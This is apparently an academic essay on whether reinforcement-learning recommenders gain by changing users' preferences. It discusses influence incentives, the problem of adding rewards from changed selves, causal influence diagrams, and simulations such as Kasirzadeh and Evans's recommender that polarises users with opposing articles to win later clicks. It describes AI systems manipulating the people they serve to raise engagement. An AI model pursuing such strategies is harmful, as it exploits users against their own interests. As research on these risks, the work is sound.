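In a more gradual model, an agent with a long horizon might ration clickbait instead of giving it up. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) divides recommendations into "Chocolate", which gets more engagement now, and "Kale", which gets less. Each Kale item slowly raises the user's satisfaction with the service, each Chocolate item lowers it, and average engagement is proportional to satisfaction. The best choice is Kale when satisfaction is low and Chocolate once it is above a certain level. So the agent first wins back a dissatisfied user with better material, then serves Chocolate and lets satisfaction fall somewhat. Winning the user back also counts as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, though few users would object to it.

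According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They point out that the same step could also reward other kinds of influence, such as encouraging addictive use, which takes too long to establish for a system with a short horizon to discover. The effect of a longer horizon therefore depends on which kinds of influence are available and when each one raises or lowers the system's reward.

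### Whether a learner would find it

Training will not necessarily produce an optimal policy. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would be rewarded, *revealed* to a learner if that learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner actually does pick it up. With a myopic algorithm, an incentive can be present but not revealed. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which incentives have been revealed to a learner, because a system that leaves its users' preferences alone may have had too little training or capacity to learn to change them.

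Recommenders have particular difficulty learning their long-term effects on users. Mladenov and colleagues cite evidence that changes in the quality and number of advertisements alter people's readiness to click over months. A recommendation policy can therefore affect a user over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. Any single recommendation contributes very little to that long-term effect, and the immediate difference between a good click and a bad one often swamps the contribution. The system also has to infer the user's satisfaction from noisy behaviour.

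In the Chocolate and Kale model, the long-term values of the two choices differed only slightly, even with satisfaction fully visible. When noise was added to the satisfaction level, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run ten times, produced practically indistinguishable estimates for Chocolate and Kale except at the highest levels of satisfaction. The resulting policies were very poor. The model is deliberately simple. Real users change for many more reasons, so they should be harder to learn about.

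This is a reason not to assume that a deployed recommender has found a rewarding way to change its users just because one exists. The obstacle isn't permanent, though, because Mladenov and colleagues propose making the system repeat the same kind of recommendation for several steps, so that small long-term effects add up and become easier to detect. They wanted to help recommenders learn what keeps users satisfied, and they count creating new interests among the main promises of reinforcement learning in this field. But their method works on differences in long-term reward whatever the source, so it could also help a system detect the gain from converting someone like Bob.

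## What is assumed when the rewards of earlier and later selves are added

Over thirty steps, Bob's system earns 2,800 points if it makes him a conspiracy theorist and 300 if it leaves him alone. A defender of the real-time objective could accept this result and say that the system should convert him. Natural Bob gives −100 instead of 10 at the first step, a loss of 110 points. Influenced Bob gives 100 instead of 10 at each of the other twenty-nine steps, a gain of 2,610. If the scores are right, Bob ends up 2,500 points ahead, and it seems odd to refuse him that because of one bad step.

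People sometimes make choices like this for themselves. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks how a person should decide when their values may change, and describes Aneri, who can become either a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. She expects police work to make her value conformity more, and she would then value the police job at 10. Conservation work would leave her values as they are. If she gives her present self a weight of α and her later self 1 − α, the police job is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7. It isn't obviously irrational to take a job because one expects to come to value it more. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* suggests that people even have an obligation to consider their future selves' values, though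 they may give their present values somewhat more weight.

One difference is that Aneri makes her own choice, while the system chooses for Bob. It is also hard to see what anyone owes to influenced Bob, who will exist only if the system creates him. If it leaves Bob alone, he will never want the conspiracy theories. But Aneri's future police self will also exist only if Aneri joins the police, so this second objection alone does not defeat the defender's view.

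The defender needs two premises to get from the scores to the verdict. One is that value adds up over time, so that thirty steps are worth the sum of their individual values. The other is that different selves score on the same scale, so that a point from influenced Bob is worth as much as a point from natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists have contested both premises, and refer readers to a 2022 talk by Niko Kolodny, *AI Safety and Preference Change*, for purely philosophical arguments against the objective.

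### Adding up over time

The total doesn't depend on the order of the rewards. Suppose Bob spent twenty-nine steps as a contented conspiracy theorist, then became his natural self at the last step and was horrified by what the system was showing him. The total would again be 2,800, but many people would think this a worse story than one in which the horror comes first and passes. Among the critics Carroll and colleagues cite, the philosopher James Griffin rejected what he called the "totting-up" model of well-being, and Connie Rosati discusses the view that how we think of our life's storyline contributes to our well-being in its own right. Derek Parfit's objections include the case of a person offered a lifelong supply of an addictive drug. The person's many satisfied cravings would add up to a large total, but few people would want it.

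A sum also allows a small gain to outweigh any loss if the gain lasts long enough. The same difficulty is familiar from comparing populations, where enough lives barely worth living can add up to more than a smaller number of excellent ones. Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, argues that principles opposed to simple addition sometimes apply within a single life too. With real-time reward, the loss can be very large and the gain very small. Suppose natural Bob scored the first conspiracy theory at −1,000,000, and influenced Bob gave 11 points per step, only one more than natural Bob gives when left alone. After a little over a million steps, converting him would still have earned more than leaving him alone.

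Carroll and colleagues do not base their argument on this premise, but all eight objectives they compare are built from sums of rewards, and they say they implicitly endorse adding. A designer who rejects adding could instead score the whole history at the end, which their formalism allows, but would then need another account of how the moments of a life combine. Carroll and colleagues try to stay neutral on whether different selves' scores are comparable.

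### Putting two selves on one scale

Pettigrew describes a standard way to measure how strongly someone values an outcome by the risks they would take for it. We give the outcome they value least any number a, and the one they value most any larger number b. To score another outcome o, we find the probability p at which they are indifferent between getting o for certain and a gamble that gives the most valued outcome with probability p and the least valued otherwise. The score of o is (1 − p)a + pb. If p is 0.7, o scores 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Both scales describe the same preferences, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

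The choice of scale doesn't affect which policy is best for one person with stable preferences and a fixed horizon, but it matters a great deal once the agent adds scores from two selves. Pettigrew compares adding such scores without a common scale to averaging the Earth's temperature from Celsius readings in one hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings in the other.

Bob's case shows how much can depend on it. Divide all of influenced Bob's scores by ten, so that he gives conspiracy theories 10 and inaction −10. He has the same preferences as before and would accept the same gambles. Converting him now earns

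−100 + 10(H − 1) = 10H − 110,

which is less than the 10H for leaving him alone at every horizon. The original numbers favour conversion from the third step onwards only because they treat 100 of influenced Bob's points as ten times as much as 10 of natural Bob's.

Engagement can hide this problem because it has a standard unit. An hour of viewing is the same length whoever watches, so a recommender can easily add up the hours. But an hour may not be worth as much to someone who can't stop watching as it was to the same person when they chose each programme.

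In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) studied people who make a spending plan and later abandon it because a pleasure matters more to them as it gets closer. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals," he wrote, so comparing a person's interests at different times raises the same problems as comparing different people's. He imagined a family of brothers who share the yearly income from an estate. The eldest always decides how to divide it, and each year the eldest dies and the next brother takes over. Each brother cares about a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction, but their weights differ. Strotz saw no impartial way to say whose weights are correct.

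Strotz's case is easier than Bob's in one respect. Strotz's consumer changes only how much weight each date gets, and never how good a given amount of consumption on a given date would be, while Bob's two selves disagree about what is good. Strotz also thought some comparison was possible. In his view, someone living in the mid-1950s was probably as good a judge as anybody of how to weigh their own interests in 1960 against those in 1970.

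### Two selves who agree

Carroll and colleagues' example of a changed person who scores everything higher isolates the second premise, because both of the person's selves want the system never to influence them. Self 0 scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while self 1 scores them at 25 and 20. The person becomes self 1 at the next step if the system influences them and self 0 if it does not. Since the two selves agree on what the system should do, the case is not normatively ambiguous by Carroll and colleagues' definition.

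Over ten steps, the policy with the highest real-time reward is nevertheless to influence the person nine times and then stop:

| Step | Who scores it | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self 0 | Influence | 0 |
| 2 to 9 | Self 1 | Influence | 8 × 20 = 160 |
| 10 | Self 1 | Leave alone | 25 |
| Total | | | 185 |

Leaving the person alone throughout earns 50 points. If self 0 scored all ten steps of both policies, inaction would get 50 points and influence 5; if self 1 did, inaction would get 250 and influence 205. Each self therefore prefers inaction by 45 points, but the real-time total is 135 points higher for influence.

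The 135 points come entirely from the difference in level between the two selves. Self 1's scores are self 0's with 20 added, so the selves use units of the same size, and both take 5 points off for an influence action. Nine influence actions lose 45 points, but they give the person nine steps as self 1, each with a bonus of 20, for a gain of 180. If the bonus were 4 instead of 20, the system would never influence this person, because each action would lose more than it gained. Yet self 1 would make the same choices with either bonus. The size of the added constant affects what the system does only because the system's actions determine how many steps self 1 scores.

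The defender can reply that the 20 points might measure a real benefit. Suppose the influence is a foul-tasting tablet that lifts a person out of a long depression. They dislike taking it both before and after it works, but everything else in their life becomes much better. Most people would say they should take it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this reading of their example and ask whether the system should move the person to where they experience higher reward. They answer that when all of a person's selves agree, the system should respect their judgement, and that each self's scores should already reflect how it compares its own life with the other's.

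That answer seems right about anyone who understands what the tablet does and still refuses it. But a depressed person who understood would probably want the tablet, and would then score taking it above 0. The two selves would no longer agree on inaction, and the example wouldn't apply. This is easy to overlook in the formalism because, as Carroll and colleagues say, its reward functions cannot directly score the change from one cognitive state to another. A wish to become a happier person can appear only as a higher score for the action that causes the change. Another possible explanation for the 20 points is that self 1 simply uses higher numbers, as some guests give every hotel at least four stars.

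### Ways to fix the scale

One proposal for comparing different people's scores, which Pettigrew calls the *zero-one rule*, scores everyone's worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 1. If the two actions are the only outcomes, natural Bob gives 1 for inaction and 0 for conspiracy theories, and influenced Bob does the reverse. Converting Bob then earns H − 1 and leaving him alone earns H, so inaction wins by one point at every horizon. The rule also gives self 0 and self 1 identical scores, which removes any gain from influencing them.

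The rule has other faults. Pettigrew imagines Michael, who keeps thinking of more horrible ways for life to go. Each one becomes his new worst outcome and is scored 0, which raises the scores of other outcomes. A lemon ice cream then scores higher, though Michael doesn't value it any more than before. The rule would also reward an agent for giving people preferences that are easy to satisfy. Someone whose greatest wish is for fast food scores 1 whenever they get it, while someone who wants to recover their health may spend months at 0.6. An agent adding up these scores would get a higher total by replacing the wish for health with the wish for fast food.

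The economist John Harsanyi proposed relying on empathy instead. Someone who knows two people well can ask whether they would rather be the first person in one situation or the second in another, and can compare gambles over such combinations of person and situation. This puts both people's scores on a single scale. Applying this method to one person over time would require natural Bob to imagine accurately what life is like for influenced Bob. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot do this for experiences that transform them, such as becoming a parent, which are often the cases where the comparison matters most.

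Pettigrew rejects both methods for selves that change but thinks a closely related one works. He thinks the strength of a desire is a real quantity that shows in hope, disappointment and willingness to take risks. If he is right, it makes sense to ask whether influenced Bob cares ten times as much as natural Bob, and the defender's second premise could be true. The system would still need scores that measure the strength of desires. Carroll and colleagues doubt that existing methods of learning rewards are accurate enough for anyone to be confident in such comparisons.

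### Exaggerated scores

Another defence is that the problem lies in Bob's numbers. On this view, if becoming a conspiracy theorist were really terrible for him, natural Bob's objection should grow with the length of time he would spend as one. Natural Bob scores only the first step, so that score would have to reflect his whole objection. Over thirty steps, influenced Bob contributes 2,900 and inaction earns 300, so natural Bob could keep the system from converting him by scoring the first step below −2,600.

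Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, in which people misstate their preferences to get the result they want. If natural Bob may choose his score with the result in mind, so may influenced Bob. Suppose natural Bob enters −2,700, which is low enough to prevent conversion. Influenced Bob then raises his own score from 100 to 200 per step, and conversion earns 3,100. Natural Bob now has to go below −5,500 to prevent it, and influenced Bob can respond by raising his score again. This can continue indefinitely because each can always beat the other's number.

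The comparison is a little unfair to natural Bob. He would value thirty steps of conspiracy theories at −3,000, so a large first score could be his sincere view of everything that follows from the first step rather than a bluff. But influenced Bob also has sincere views about all thirty steps, and someone would have to decide how often each version of Bob may enter such a view and how much it counts.

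A limited scale would stop the escalation. If scores must lie between −100 and 100 and both selves exaggerate as much as they can, each gives 100 to the action he prefers and −100 to the other. Leaving Bob alone then earns 100H and converting him earns 100H − 200. The result is the same as under the zero-one rule because, in both cases, the scores reflect only which action each self prefers, not how strongly he prefers it.

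### Bob and Diana

Even if all these problems were solved, and the scores were sincere and on one scale, Bob and Diana (the tired woman with the AI personal trainer) would still be identical in the model. Real-time reward would still favour influencing both, although many people want the system to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana.

Carroll and colleagues use the pair to argue that the right behaviour, even if one exists, may not be identifiable from the mathematical structure of a problem. They imagine an agent that starts at random in either Bob's situation or Diana's. If it should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, every general objective will make it act wrongly in one of the two situations. They assume those verdicts for the sake of argument and are unsure about Diana. A reader who thinks the agent should treat Bob and Diana alike has no reason to accept the conclusion from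 this pair.

The person's approval does not separate the cases either. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging people towards better choices, proposed that a nudge should leave people better off as judged by themselves. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses Paul and Sunstein's objection that when a nudge changes someone's values, the person may approve of it afterwards only because of that change. Energised Diana approves of the nudge, but influenced Bob also approves of the conspiracy theories. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew proposes a stricter test, that the person must judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. If the scores stand for those judgements, Bob's system fails this test, and so does Diana's trainer, because tired Diana wants to be left alone.

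An obvious objection is that the model leaves out too much, including Diana's past. She has presumably been energetic before and knows how it feels, and she may have installed the trainer because she expected to be tired. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but reply that designers will find it very hard to include everything relevant, especially as numerical rewards. Designers could plausibly learn the same or nearly the same scores in two situations that call for opposite behaviour.

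So the example leaves open that the scores matter and that some fact about Bob and Diana could justify treating them differently. A fuller model might include the rested Diana who set up the trainer on Sunday and who would give a high score to a nudge on Tuesday evening. Her case would then differ from Bob's in the model, but the designer would still have to decide how much weight to give Sunday's Diana relative to the Diana on the couch.

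## User tampering: a causal analysis of recommender systems

To tell whether Bob's system gains by changing him, we need to know his scores and how many steps the change takes. Designers of real recommenders rarely have these numbers, but they do know roughly what affects what. For example, they know that recommendations affect clicks and that clicks determine the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans ask how much designers can conclude from this kind of knowledge alone.

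### What the recommender knows about a user

The analysis starts with a Markov decision process that resembles recent reinforcement learning recommenders for news and social media. The state records user engagement with recent recommendations, for example the number of clicks in each category of article over the last hour, six hours and day. An action recommends one item or a bundle of items. The reward is based on engagement, so the system can calculate it by comparing the state before and after a recommendation.

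A reinforcement learner needs this record to connect its recommendations with their later results. Without it, the system would lose its advantage over simpler methods. But the record contains only what users did, not why.

### Causal influence diagrams

Kasirzadeh and Evans represent the problem with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph that shows which variables in a decision problem affect which others. It has three kinds of node:

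- a *decision node*, a square, is a choice the agent makes;
- a *chance node*, a circle, is a feature of the world whose value may be partly random;
- a *utility node*, a diamond, is a reward the agent tries to maximise.

A solid arrow from X to Y means that Y can depend directly on X. A dashed arrow from X into a decision node means that the agent knows X when it decides. Arrows never form a loop, so a process that runs for many steps needs new nodes for each step.

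*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the students' test results, which are the lecturer's utility. Illness also affects attendance, but no arrow leads from the decision to illness, because posting a lecture online doesn't make students ill.

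One causal diagram can cover many systems, whatever learning algorithm they use, but this generality means that an arrow doesn't show how large an effect is or whether it is an increase or a decrease. A missing arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out any direct effect, so a diagram is most likely to mislead by leaving something out.

### Two students with the same clicks

The simplest diagram of a recommender has three nodes for each step t: the click record Sₜ, the recommendation Aₜ and the reward Rₜ. The record and the recommendation affect the next record, Sₜ₊₁, and the reward depends on both records. The diagram omits the user's interests, which would be harmless if the record held everything about the past that matters for the next click, as the Markov assumption requires.

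In Kasirzadeh and Evans's example, two students click on the same articles, one out of interest in politics and the other because of the photographs, so the recommender is in the same state with both. If it now recommends an article on federal politics, the simple diagram implies that both are equally likely to click, but the student interested in politics is more likely to. Something outside the record must therefore affect what happens next.

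Kasirzadeh and Evans add a chance node, written here as θₜ, for the interests that a user has at step t and that their observed behaviour does not reveal. They use "interests", "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, so θₜ is close to what Carroll and colleagues call a cognitive state. But for Carroll and colleagues, θ determines how the person scores an outcome, whereas in the recommender model every click earns the same reward whoever makes it, and θₜ affects how likely the user is to click.

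The new node adds two important arrows. One runs from θₜ to the next record, because interests affect clicks. The other runs from the recommendation Aₜ to θₜ₊₁, because what people read may change their interests.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign of the record would easily remove the influence of hidden interests. A designer might also reward the system for the time a user spends on an article after clicking. For that case, they add a second hidden variable to their diagram, because users with identical records may also differ in how long they read. Recommendations can affect this variable too, and the original arrows remain.

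The example of the two students supports only the arrow from interests to clicks. The students would react differently to the federal politics article even if nothing they read ever changed them. Kasirzadeh and Evans base the arrow from recommendations to interests on the intuitive idea that people's interests respond to what they read, and they do not model how. This is enough to justify an arrow, which requires only that some effect is possible. But the rest of the analysis depends on this arrow, and the arrow does not show how much real recommenders change their users.

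### Two routes from a recommendation to a reward

Designers want a recommendation to earn its reward through the click record:

Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ.

The system recommends an article, the user clicks on it, the click enters the record, and the system receives a reward. Once the diagram includes hidden interests, it also contains another route:

Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁.

Here the recommendation changes the user's interests, which makes the user more likely to click on a later recommendation, and that click produces the reward. The change can last for many steps before it produces any reward.

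The agent can exploit this without a model of the user's interests. It only has to learn by trial and error that some sequences of recommendations get more clicks than others.

In this diagram, changed interests affect only later rewards, so an agent that counted only Rₜ would gain nothing by changing them. But this depends on how much time one step covers. In Carey and colleagues' diagram, a recommender makes a single decision about what to show and then collects clicks over some period. The user's opinions can change during that period and affect the clicks, so the unwanted path from decision to reward through the user's opinions can exist even within one step.

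Kasirzadeh and Evans describe routes that pass only through the click record as intended and safe. "Safe" seems too generous, because a recommender that keeps offering betting tips to a compulsive gambler may harm the gambler without changing their interests.

### Control incentives and instrumental goals

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can affect its reward by way of that variable. Tom Everitt and colleagues introduced the term in *Agent Incentives* (2021), and Carey and colleagues had earlier defined a "control incentive" formally. Let X be the variable, U the total reward and d an action that the agent could have taken but did not. Write X_d for the value that X would have had under d. Now keep the agent's actual action, but give X the value X_d and let this affect whatever depends on X. Call the resulting reward U(X_d). There is a control incentive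 on X if, under every optimal policy, some situation can arise in which some alternative d gives

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

An agent has a control incentive on X only if it can change X and the change affects its reward. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but it has no control incentive on the resignation if none of its moves could cause it.

Carey and colleagues prove that, for problems with a single decision, a diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when arrows lead from the decision to X and from X to a reward.

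If no path runs from the decision through X to the reward, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the reward. Replacing X with X_d then makes no difference, so there is no incentive. If there is such a path, Carey and colleagues construct a case in which the incentive exists. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The reward then equals the agent's choice, so the agent should choose 1. If X instead took the value it would have under a choice of 0, the reward would fall from 1 to 0.

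A diagram can therefore rule out a control incentive, but it cannot establish that a particular system has one, because a path shows only that some set of numbers would produce the incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans speak more loosely of an incentive being present wherever there is a path. Carey and colleagues warn that ruling out an incentive on one variable means little if another variable is a proxy for it. An agent that gains by making a user angry may well change the user's opinions too, even if it gains nothing from changing them.

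Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a further condition. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its expected reward. For a recommender to have an instrumental goal to change a user's interests, there must be an arrow from recommendations to interests, and some particular change in those interests must bring in more clicks.

Suppose a recommender chooses the first item a user sees and always follows it with an ordinary political article. The user initially clicks on such articles with probability 0.3. The first item can be another ordinary political article, which doesn't change the user's interests, or a provocative post. The user clicks on the post with probability only 0.1, but seeing it makes them more interested in politics.

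| First item | Chance of first click | Chance of second click | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary article | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Provocative post, strong effect on interests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Provocative post, weak effect | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Provocative post, no effect | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If the effect is strong, the recommender gets the most clicks by provoking the user, so it has an instrumental goal to change their interests. If the effect is weak, it gets more clicks by not provoking them, because the post loses 0.2 clicks now and gains only 0.15 later. The weak case still meets the formal definition of a control incentive. If the recommender kept its ordinary first article but the user somehow acquired the interests that the post would have produced, expected clicks would be 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75 instead of 0.6.

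It is less clear whether the weak case involves an instrumental goal. The user's greater interest increases the reward, but the agent loses more reward by causing it than it gains. Kasirzadeh and Evans also describe the goal as attainable when the agent can increase its expected reward by influencing users' interests, which suggests that this loss should count. On that reading, the weak case involves no instrumental goal.

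The theorem covers one decision, but a recommender makes thousands. It can be applied to each recommendation separately if the rule for choosing later ones is treated as fixed, but the result then depends on that rule. If the second article in the example were always about gardening, the recommender would gain nothing from a user who was keener on politics.

### When tampering is learnable and when a system exploits it

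Kasirzadeh and Evans use these ideas to define user tampering in two ways. Tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at some step. This means an opportunity to tamper exists, though the recommender may never find it.

The paper's test for whether a trained system *exploits* tampering compares two policies. The first, π, is the policy the system actually learned. The second, π′, is the policy the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The system exploits tampering if π and π′ recommend different things in at least one state. In the example with the strong effect, training should lead the system to recommend the provocative post. If the post could not affect the user's interests, the same training should lead it to recommend the ordinary article, which would earn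 0.6 clicks instead of the post's 0.4. A recommender that learned to show the post would therefore exploit tampering.

This comparison is hard to make in practice because a platform cannot train a second recommender on real users whom its recommendations do not affect. It would need simulated users and a model of how real users would behave without the effect. The effect is easy to switch off in a simulation, but Kasirzadeh and Evans do not report a second training run of this kind. They judge that their recommender exploits tampering based on the pattern of its recommendations.

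Training is also partly random, so two runs of the same algorithm on the same kind of users can produce policies that differ in some rarely visited state. A single difference is enough to meet the definition. Comparing many runs with and without the effect would separate differences caused by the effect from those due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the definitions, as worded, do not guarantee Kasirzadeh and Evans's claim that tampering must be learnable for it to occur in a learned policy. Suppose listeners start out playing a recommended rock track with probability 0.5 and a jazz track with probability 0.3, and that hearing five jazz tracks raises the probability for jazz to 0.6. A recommender that counts only the next play learns to offer jazz to someone who has just heard five jazz tracks. If music did not affect taste, it would offer that person rock. The two policies differ,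 so this recommender meets the definition of exploiting tampering. But it only responds to changes in taste and gains nothing by causing them, because it ignores all later plays.

The definition of user tampering also covers a system that learns not to change its users. In the clickbait example, the recommender would always choose the misleading headline if recommendations could not affect trust. Because they can, a recommender with a long enough horizon learns to show news and keep users' trust. This difference in policy meets the definition, though few people would call it tampering.

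One could repair part of this by leaving users' reactions as they are and removing only the reward the agent gets from changing them. A recommender would then count as exploiting tampering if removing that reward would change what it learned. The jazz recommender would not count, since it never gained from changing anyone. The recommender that gives up clickbait still would, because it gains from how its choices affect users' trust.

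Neither definition mentions harm. Kasirzadeh and Evans introduce user tampering as manipulation, but their formal conditions do not refer to deception, consent or the user's welfare. Suppose a recommender shows someone easy chess videos because people who learn the game go on to watch hundreds of harder ones. It has an instrumental goal to change the viewer's interests, and it would choose differently if the videos had no such effect. This is tampering by both definitions, even if the viewer is delighted with their new hobby. Objecting to a particular case requires a further argument about how the change affects the person or how the system causes it.

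### Changes that earn the agent nothing

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe user tampering as a means to more engagement, whereas Carroll and colleagues' influence incentive also covers side effects. For example, a recommender that counts only the next click has an influence incentive to show clickbait to a trusting user, but no instrumental goal to disillusion them. Carey's *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024) similarly defines an *impact incentive*, which covers an agent's influence on a variable both as a means to reward and as a side effect.

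Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive does not include every control incentive, although they call it broader than earlier definitions based on causal diagrams. In the example of the provocative post with a weak effect, there is a control incentive under the formal definition, but no influence incentive, because the only optimal policy leaves the user's interests alone.

Changes that earn reward merit separate attention because training pushes an agent to find more effective ways of causing them, whereas it does not push the agent to enlarge side effects for their own sake. Much of the work on removing control incentives therefore assumes that side effects will be less harmful. Carroll and colleagues doubt this. They note that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, who formalised the assumption as "stability", also gave a simulated recommender for which it fails. If clickbait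 makes a user cynical, the harm is the same whether or not the recommender gained from it.

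## Simulated recommenders that learn to shift their users' preferences

To test whether a recommender would learn to benefit from changing its users' preferences, researchers train it on simulated users, which are programs with rules for when they click and how their tastes shift. Researchers can read these users' preferences directly, which no platform can do with real users.

### Profiling, polarising and serving

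Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user is represented by three numbers, which are the probabilities that they click on an article from each source. The recommender trains on five users.

| User | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
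| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

These users' preferences change only when they see an article from the opposing side. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans cap the probabilities at 0.75 because users who clicked on everything from their own side seemed unrealistic to them. They based the effect on research suggesting that opposing views on social media can polarise people, and they describe their version as greatly simplified.

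The recommender earns one point per click and discounts later clicks with a factor γ of 0.999. Its only input is a record of how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked on, so it has no direct access to the three probabilities. There are just under two million possible records. The learning algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate of the total future reward for each record and each possible recommendation. After every step, it moves the relevant estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the highest estimate for the next step.

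Industrial systems would use deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans preferred the tabular version because it provably converges on the optimal policy. However, the proof relies on the Markov assumption, which this record does not satisfy. The meaning of five clicks on left-wing articles depends on whether they came before or after any right-wing articles, but the record is the same in both cases. The learned policy may therefore not be optimal.

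Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the trained recommender 10,000 times on each user. With left-wing users, it mostly followed a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the run, it showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often than at the start. With right-wing users, it mostly followed the same strategy, but with left-wing and right-wing articles swapped.

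The recommender showed centrists articles that matched their initial preferences, without a polarising phase. Centrists are therefore a partial control group, since the recommender could not polarise them. It also used the polarising strategy on four users who were not in the training, including one who clicked on left-wing articles with probability 0.5 and on anything else with probability 0.05. Repeated training runs led to the same policy with small variations.

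### What polarising is worth

A short calculation shows why the strategy pays. Suppose the recommender already knows that it has the strong-left user. If it shows only left-wing articles, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose instead that it first shows m right-wing articles, and that these raise the probability of a left-wing click to the cap of 0.75. It can then expect

0.1m + 0.75(30 − m) = 22.5 − 0.65m

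clicks. This exceeds 12 as long as m is at most 16, so the recommender could spend more than half the run on unwelcome articles and still come out ahead. If four were enough, it would expect 19.9 clicks, about two-thirds more than by serving the user as they were.

Polarising the user can increase total clicks even if it doesn't reach the cap. One right-wing article followed by 29 left-wing ones yields 0.1 + 29 × 0.4p clicks, where p is the average factor by which the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article is multiplied. This exceeds the 12 clicks from 30 left-wing articles if p is above about 1.026, so the opposing article has to make the user only about 3 per cent more likely to click on their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans's description of the model requires only that p be greater than 1, but the strength of the incentive depends on how large p is.

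Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the trained recommender with a crude baseline policy, which chooses sources at random for the first ten steps and then sticks to whichever has the best click rate so far. The baseline earned similar rewards. They infer that a recommender could do about as well without exploiting user tampering, and they find it worrying that training kept producing the tampering policy anyway.

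That inference is doubtful, because the baseline polarises users too. On average, a third of its ten random articles come from the opposing side. If the strong-left user never changed, the baseline's expected total would be at most 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.4 = 10 clicks, fewer than from always showing left-wing articles. If the random articles polarised the user up to the cap, the expected total could be 17 or more. The baseline's good results may therefore depend on accidental polarisation. A fairer baseline would be trained on unchanging users, as the paper's own definition of exploiting tampering requires.

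*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis by Sparr (2022), is the closest follow-up and simulates users in more detail. Each user's political belief is a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right). An article moves the user's belief towards its own position if the two are less than 1 apart, and away from it if they are further apart. Users who keep seeing articles they don't click on become dissatisfied and may leave. When Sparr recommended articles at random, users began leaving after about 30 articles on average, and all had left after about 80.

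Polarising users is riskier for a recommender when they can leave. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender spends its second phase on articles that most users ignore, and it loses only those clicks. If users could leave, it would also risk losing every later click. Sparr was mainly interested in the danger that someone might deliberately reward a recommender for moving people's beliefs in a chosen direction, whereas in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation nobody rewards the polarisation itself.

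### Learning how users change from past data

To avoid such effects, a platform would first have to predict them without knowing how its users' preferences change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to infer this from the records that platforms already keep. They still needed simulated users to check the results.

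In the simulation, a user's preference and an item's content are each a direction on a circle, measured in degrees. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. At each step the recommender presents a mix of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The user tends to pick items that are common in the slate and close to their preference.

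Carroll and colleagues designed their simulated users to choose most consistently when their preferences are around 270°, with a second, weaker peak in consistency at 80°. Consistent users more often pick items that suit them, which produces more engagement, so preferences near 270° are easy to satisfy. Users start with preferences around 130°.

The rule for how users' preferences change is adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. At each step, users compare how much they would enjoy the items they expect to see under a new preference and under their present one. They expect the most common kind of item in the current slate to be even more common in the next. If three kinds of item make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a slate, users expect about 78, 17 and 5 per cent next time. Because users come to want what they expect to be offered, a recommender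 can shift their preferences by filling the slate with one kind of item.

The method for estimating these shifts uses only past slates and choices:

1. A neural network reads a user's slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over their next preference.
2. A choice model converts this into a probability that the user will pick each item in the next slate. The researchers have to supply the choice model themselves.
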